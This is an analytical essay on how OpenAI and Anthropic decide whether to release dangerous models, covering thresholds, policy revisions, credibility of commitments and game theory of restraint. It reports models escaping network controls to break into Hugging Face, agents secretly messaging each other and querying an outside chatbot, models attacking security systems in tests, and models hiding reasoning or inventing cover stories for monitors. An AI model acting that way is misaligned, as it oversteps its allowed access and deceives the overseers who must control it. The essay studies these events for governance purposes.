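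The other two companies designed this step differently. As Karnofsky describes it, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed critical capability levels and protections, but left the company to match protections to levels case by case. Anthropic at first tied its thresholds to numbered safety levels, modelled on US government rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and removed its earlier promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models, and roadmaps of its safety goals. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has been able to request an outside review of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

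Adding up the risk across models can catch dangers that testing each one against a threshold misses, because several models can each fall just below the threshold and still be dangerous together. But no one can predict from an estimate of total risk what the company will do about it.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

When an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, staff list each way it could cause severe harm, the protection against it, and how well that protection works. They consider harm from malicious users and from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. For malicious users, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions,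 that it cannot do much alone, or that people and other AI systems would notice and stop it.

The advisory group then judges whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This requires both a technical assessment and a decision about how much risk is too much, for which the framework gives no number. The group considers the model's capability, the harm it could lead to, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that already exists because of other companies' models, but the framework does not list the model's benefits as a factor.

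In the invented example above, a 1% chance of disaster was acceptable only because the release would bring 10 units of benefit. Without a figure for that benefit, the group has no stated reason to accept more risk from a model that would speed up cancer research than from one that would write better advertisements. However, a company's staff can nearly always imagine great benefits from their own product, and a fixed limit on risk stops them from using those benefits to excuse a weak safeguard.

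### When a rival has already released a similar model

If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" and lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

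The reasoning is that an attacker who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. This resembles the argument that "if we don't, someone else will", except that a rival must already have released such a model, not just be expected to.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a competitor's rate 5. OpenAI could go down to 6. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not use it to go lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker. Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, provided they agreed on how to measure them. But no agreed scale exists, and each company may sincerely believe its own safeguards are better. A third developer that accepted no such limit could still lead both companies to lower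 their safeguards to just above its own level.

Rivals affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not use this clause, because its advisory group routinely considers the risk from competing models.

### Who asks whether the capability is wanted

The steps in OpenAI's release process before the last one don't require anyone to show that people would be better off with the capability, or to ask those who might be harmed. OpenAI argues for the benefits separately. In August 2026, while it was delaying Astra, the company said that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. This is a claim about desirability, and it names who should benefit. It is a good argument for giving such a model to people who protect hospitals and power stations, but a much weaker one for giving it to everybody.

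Anthropic came closer to asking the question directly in a non-binding plan from October 2024. It intended to relax its usual safeguards for some partners after vetting their general trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". A partner would have to show that its purpose was good, which nobody has to show for the model as a whole. Anthropic would still decide what counted as beneficial.

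At OpenAI, the board committee that oversees the leadership's decisions can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's governance.

### The reviews between research, staff use and release

A framework that applied only on release day would miss much of what a model does beforehand. In November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described separate protections for each stage of a model's life. A detailed account appears in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

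| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code | Alignment, automatic filters, monitoring | Further safety tests, automated attacks on its safeguards, a review of warnings from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
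| Release | Customers' data and systems | Alignment, automatic filters, investigation of misuse | |

OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so the company relies on isolation at that stage. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests it on recorded tasks from its internal coding assistant and looks for bad behavior, such as getting around a security restriction.

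The research stage also includes a way to stop a model quickly. OpenAI needed this after an incident on 20 September, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot during training. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

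The company also wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which OpenAI defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". With a safety case, an inconclusive test counts against release, because the developer has to show why the risk is acceptably low. Under a simple capability threshold, the same test favours release, because the developer can go ahead unless its tests show that the model is dangerous. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

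Safety cases would be a substantial improvement for models too capable for the simpler tests. But OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and the company would both write the argument and judge it. Even a perfect safety case would show only that a model was safe enough, and people could still reasonably object to its purpose.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for anything. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed the model's development and told the White House that it would delay the release.

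The 2025 framework defined Critical ability but did not specify the safeguards for it, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, after Astra had come close to the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also begun monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, using a method that adds about 20% to the computing cost.

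OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other, expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

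The same announcement confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it had first raised the alarm. The release was broad, but with limits on what people could do:

- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
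- The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still falls short of Karnofsky's standard that a determined person should reliably fail. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and account checks for requests that the model fails to refuse. The case for release depends on those other layers, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a comparable figure for all of them together.

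The evidence on misalignment is also mixed. OpenAI deliberately gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. This makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence, because a model with more control over its written reasoning is better able to hide its reasons.

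In December, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside test of both models. OpenAI rates the later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical as well, and has released it to the public with cyber safeguards. The report describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building the network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and expected it to hold for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

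| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out several limits to the result. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A real company with alert staff might have caught them. The test is still strong evidence of what the models can do, and the institute thinks it supports the Critical rating. But because the safeguards were off, the test did not measure whether those in the public version work, and the decision to release depended on that. The results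 also appeared three months after GPT-6 Astra was released, too late for the public to use them in judging that decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of users

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted some of its abilities. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected organisations.

A developer that limits who can use a model can rely less on the model's refusals, because a criminal would first have to get or steal an account. Its partners can also do defensive work that a public model with strict safeguards might block. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, which is a drawback of putting the restriction in the model.

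A small company or a public hospital may need help with its security as much as a large technology firm does, but it is less likely to be chosen for access. Restricting access also works only while the abilities are scarce. Once a rival offers similar abilities to everyone, defenders who were left out face attackers who have them.

### Why keeping a model inside does not make it safe

A developer could avoid having to choose users by releasing nothing. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' newest internal models could be released safely. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought executives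 had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people at both companies were debating whether to withhold future frontier models from the public.

The report relies on unnamed employees, and "many" could mean a few dozen or half the staff. But the concern about hidden reasoning is consistent with what OpenAI had published about Astra.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI had addressed the same subject six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI sees a large change in risk when a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, because the model can then act directly on the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

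The clearest evidence for both statements is the internal cyber test in July that led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a promise not to release it would not have prevented the incident. Agents that were supposed to be separate left messages for each other in an internal service for storing software, and used the same service to reach the internet. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

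An internal model can be harder to control than a public one in other ways. It may not have finished its safety training. Researchers also run models on a larger scale than customers usually do. OpenAI, for example, once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the product's filters, which is close to the condition the AI Security Institute tested.

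The developer can also use the model to build a stronger one. OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement includes a model that makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company could reach that point without releasing anything, and the public might not know. OpenAI's legal framework offers limited protection here, because its risk assessments cover models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

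Holding a model back removes one large danger, that thousands of strangers will try to misuse it. But it also keeps the model from outside defenders and researchers, who might use it to repair their own systems or notice faults the company's staff missed.

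## What makes a promise to hold back credible

A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model is credible if the company will still have reason to keep the promise once doing so puts it at a disadvantage, or if it will be unable to break the promise. Two classic works of economics explain why good intentions are not enough.

### Schelling on binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe this, but he knows that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front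 of the kidnapper, who can then expose it if the victim talks. The kidnapper can then believe the promise because breaking it would hurt the victim.

Schelling made a similar point about a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No firm wants a lawsuit, but a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have only its word that it would repay them. When a company voluntarily publishes a safety framework, outsiders can complain or take their business elsewhere, but they can rarely ask a court to enforce it.

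### Plans that are best only in advance

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can have good reason to abandon its own best plan. Suppose it wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the government saves the cost of the dams. But if they build on the plain anyway, the dams become worth their cost because there is now a town to protect, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement.

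Although the government in this example has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed, the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow and difficult to change, and suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years.

An AI company can have the same problem. A promise to pause may help it recruit cautious researchers and reassure legislators. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the company has already received most of these benefits, and keeping the promise would mainly hurt it. Its leaders may decide to go ahead even if they made the promise sincerely.

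### Promises, predictions and policies

Companies' safety documents mix several kinds of statement, and readers can easily take one for another. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | If the company releases the model without the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "We expect the safeguards to be ready in time" | Its forecast was wrong |
| Policy | "Our current rule is to wait for the safeguards" | It has departed from its rule or changed it |
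| Promise | "We will wait, and you can rely on that" | It has let down the people who relied on it |
| Binding commitment | "An outside body must approve the release, and we cannot remove it" | It must have had that body's approval |

### Four conditions and a rule

A promise to hold back is credible to outsiders if it meets four conditions:

1. Outsiders can recognise the trigger, meaning the event that brings the promise into force.
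2. They can detect a breach.
3. A breach costs the company more than it gains.
4. The company has no cheap way to rewrite the promise.

The second and third conditions combine into a simple rule. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will keep its promise when

chance of detection × loss on detection ≥ gain from release.

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model. It would gain 3 units by releasing the model and lose 5 if it were caught. If outsiders have a 0.4 chance of catching it, its expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the promise. If they have a 0.8 chance, the expected loss is 4, and it keeps the promise. The company's choice changes at 0.6, where the expected loss equals the gain.

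Now suppose the company can instead publish a new policy, give its reasons and put up with some criticism, reducing its payoff by 1.

| What the company does | Result if the chance of detection is 0.4 | Result if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it secretly | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Rewrites it openly and releases the model | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The company rewrites the promise in both cases. Better detection makes no difference, because the company rewrites it openly. It would leave the promise unchanged only if rewriting it reduced its payoff by at least 3.

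A vague trigger makes a breach harder to detect. If outsiders have a 0.5 chance of recognising that the promise has come into force, and a 0.8 chance of detecting a breach when they do, the overall chance of detection falls to 0.4 and the company breaks its promise. If a rival is about to release a similar model and the gain from breaking the promise rises from 3 to 6, the company breaks it even when it is certain to be caught, because it would lose only 5.

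The rule does not account for people who keep their word on principle. It can account for leaders who fear their own model, since they gain less from releasing it. But outsiders cannot measure how principled a company's leaders are, so they have to rely mainly on the four conditions.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented test of these ideas. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. It explicitly promised to stop training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate protections.

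The protections came in numbered levels. Anthropic had defined Level 3 in detail. That level was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them as it learned more.

Anthropic could also loosen its commitments by revising the policy, or by using a footnote that let it lower its safeguards because of what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the footnote's history. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest heavily in persuading the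 US government to act.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptable. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals' actions from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

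Several of the stronger protections went into the second group, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had also promised that, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had dropped this promise but kept all the safeguards already in place, including those of Level 3.

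They also point out that Anthropic's default has changed. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because the old text would have required it to pause and the new text lets it continue.

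### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February, that meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
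| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries many people most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Outsiders know even less, because they would have to judge several companies' unreleased models.

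### The new reports and goals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish more information. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's framework does not require its advisers to make that judgement.

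Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that the company's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and its public version left out important information.

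The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October 2026. A company can therefore meet a public goal without having threatened to pause, although in this case Anthropic chose the goal and the deadline and judged the result.

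### Whether later versions restored the promise

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and none of the revisions restored the general promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, came closest by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the listed ones. Anthropic could keep that commitment by considering a pause and deciding against it. It described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications.

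Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review in more cases, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which followed on 8 July 2026, required that at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, rather than all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

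Version 3.4 also changed what counts as a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The threshold has not been reached if AI tools are making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or falling, because Anthropic considers a steady pace weaker evidence of a coming runaway acceleration.

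That is a sensible reason, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. But both remaining promises to delay depend on the threshold. Anthropic changed the definition after finding in February that it was becoming hard to show its models were below the old threshold for automating AI research. An outsider would need to know how quickly research was going inside Anthropic to tell whether a model had crossed the new threshold.

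### The case for changing the policy

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

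The pause could also have been very long. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who led the rewriting of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against hackers working for states. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so much that the effect would be similar. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

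A promise this demanding can also bias the tests. If finding that a model has reached a threshold would stop the company's work for years, the staff who decide have a strong reason to find that it has not. Karnofsky felt that Anthropic's risk assessments were under "distortive pressure" of this kind. The problem affects any promise whose maker also judges whether its conditions have been met. A larger penalty makes an open breach less likely, but it gives the company more reason to deny that the promise applies. Staff may find it easier to be honest in a report that has no automatic consequences.

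Finally, the evidence of danger was less clear than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic turned on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

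The original plan depended partly on clear evidence, because Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky now expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone during that period, most people would see it as a false alarm. He does not rule out pausing alone in other circumstances, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

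Karnofsky objects more generally that rigid promises can force a company to do the wrong thing. He worries that the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its weights and neglect many small improvements to its ordinary security. He also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable.

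### The case against changing it

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the critics' objections. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted in advance that it would not keep its promise, and he found almost nobody who thought it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that Anthropic had still broken a promise people had relied on, and had made future promises harder to believe.

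There is good evidence that people took the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it was. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

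Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from this impression. He said they had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had made the promises sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement, including his own. He disagreed about regulation, because the commitments were supposed to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

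Anthropic may have wronged anyone who relied on the promise, even if the new policy is better. Someone who joined the company in 2024 because of the promise cannot take back two years of work. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. That is reasonable for an ordinary policy but not for a promise, because whoever made the promise will nearly always find merits in a revision once keeping it becomes hard. If nobody held the change itself against the company, the fourth condition would not be met at all.

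The critics also argue that a promise was never binding if its maker could drop it once it became expensive. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it in unfavourable conditions. Anthropic's behaviour fits this complaint fairly well, since it put the Level 3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost and withdrew its promise before reaching the levels that looked very expensive.

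A company that had honestly learned from experience might have done the same. In Kydland and Prescott's example only the date changes, so whether Anthropic's case fits depends on what it learned between 2023 and 2026. It did learn that its tests gave much less clear results than it had hoped. But METR had already warned about the danger from less careful rivals when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Karnofsky says his pessimism about regulation was not recent either. The argument about rivals was therefore already a reason not to make the promise when Anthropic made it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promise.

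### The old and new policies against the four conditions

Williams and Freund did not use the four conditions, but their analysis covers most of what is needed to apply them.

| Condition | The old promise to pause | The policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can recognise the trigger | Poorly, since Anthropic had not defined the higher levels and decided for itself when it had reached them | Worse for a delay, which also depends on rivals' unreleased models; much better for reports, which are due on a schedule |
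| They can detect a breach | Partly, since they could see a release but not check all the safeguards | Better, since the reports also cover some internal models, though Anthropic writes them |
| A breach costs more than it gains | Perhaps, since it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to act | Less likely, since Anthropic can usually go ahead without breaking a promise |
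| A rewrite is expensive | No, as the events of February proved | No, and Anthropic made four more revisions by July |

The old promise was strongest on the third condition. Williams and Freund expect that releasing a model in open breach of it would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the danger is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead. Chris Painter of METR warned that without a clear threshold at which development stops, danger may grow so gradually that no single moment causes alarm.

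Their first reaction to the new policy was mostly negative, but they came to prefer it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the company could have left the promise in its policy and then used the footnote about rivals to avoid pausing. That would have given it a reason to claim that its own model added little risk, even if that was false. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do.

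This is a good argument for honesty, but it also implies that the old promise was not credible. The new policy gives outsiders more information about the risks and less assurance about what Anthropic will do in response. That is an improvement if someone else, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release, can act on the information. Otherwise, outsiders may only know more about a danger they cannot prevent.

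Anthropic could have made stronger promises without agreeing to pause alone. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a set level of ability. Neither would burden the company much, and it would know when each applied.

The fourth condition would need a different remedy. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be far too long for AI, but even three months' notice would give employees, customers and lawmakers time to object before Anthropic could act under a looser policy.

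### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced the company would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay applied to pre-training, the first and largest stage. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

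A company can therefore hold back without having bound itself to do so. It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, but its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage, though a single day's price can move for many reasons, and Amodei published his proposals for regulation at the same time. If the delay did little damage, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when holding back would seriously hurt the company.

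The announcement also leaves most of the decisions to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot see when a training run begins, and the company will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A fixed wait is easier to check than a judgement about progress, if someone outside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, knows when it begins.

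In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for a long time and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week pause is probably too short to settle the matter. Extending it in January, with a rival about to release a stronger model, would be much better evidence.

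## What one company's restraint achieves when its rivals continue

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause partly because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. One company's restraint can still matter, depending on how soon a rival would release a dangerous model, how safe the rival's version would be, and whether the rival would also hold back if the company did. So expecting someone else to release a dangerous model doesn't by itself justify releasing one, though companies argue that it does.

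### Two games between two companies

Suppose two companies have each built the same dangerous model, and each has to decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are hypothetical and measure only how good each outcome is for the two companies.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both release | 1 each | 1 each |
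| Only one releases | 4 for that company, 0 for the other | 2 for that company, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, the company gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will hold back still does better by releasing.

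The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here a company wants to do whatever its rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above 50%. Two companies that would both prefer to hold back may still release if each thinks the other will probably release.

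According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published in September 2026, the leading AI companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Wanting that assurance fits a stag hunt better, where each company prefers to hold back if its rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by continuing even if it knows its rivals will stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a similar exchange from January, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Such statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if its rivals hold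 back and so has a reason to sound willing.

### What turns one game into the other

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out a general rule for such games. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company does better by cooperating, which for them includes being willing to delay a release, when

p × (payoff if both hold back) + (1 − p) × (payoff from holding back alone) > p × (payoff from releasing alone) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both release).

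Someone could change five things in the rule: the company's trust in its rival, p, and the four payoffs. In the stag hunt above, each of the following changes alone reduces the trust a company needs from one half to one third.

| Change in payoff | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Both holding back pays 4 instead of 3 | Customers pay more for products they consider safe |
| Holding back alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | Some customers stay with the careful company |
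| Releasing alone pays 1 instead of 2 | Courts make the company pay for the harm it causes |
| Both releasing pays 0.5 instead of 1 | Accidents damage the whole industry's reputation |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only if the payoff from releasing alone falls below 3. Customers could lower it that far if they preferred the safer company and could identify it. Suppose their disapproval reduces the payoff from 4 to 2. If both companies release, customers have no safer company to choose, so each company still gets 1. A fine, by contrast, can apply to every release. With a fine of 2, a company gets 2 if it releases alone and −1 if both release, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

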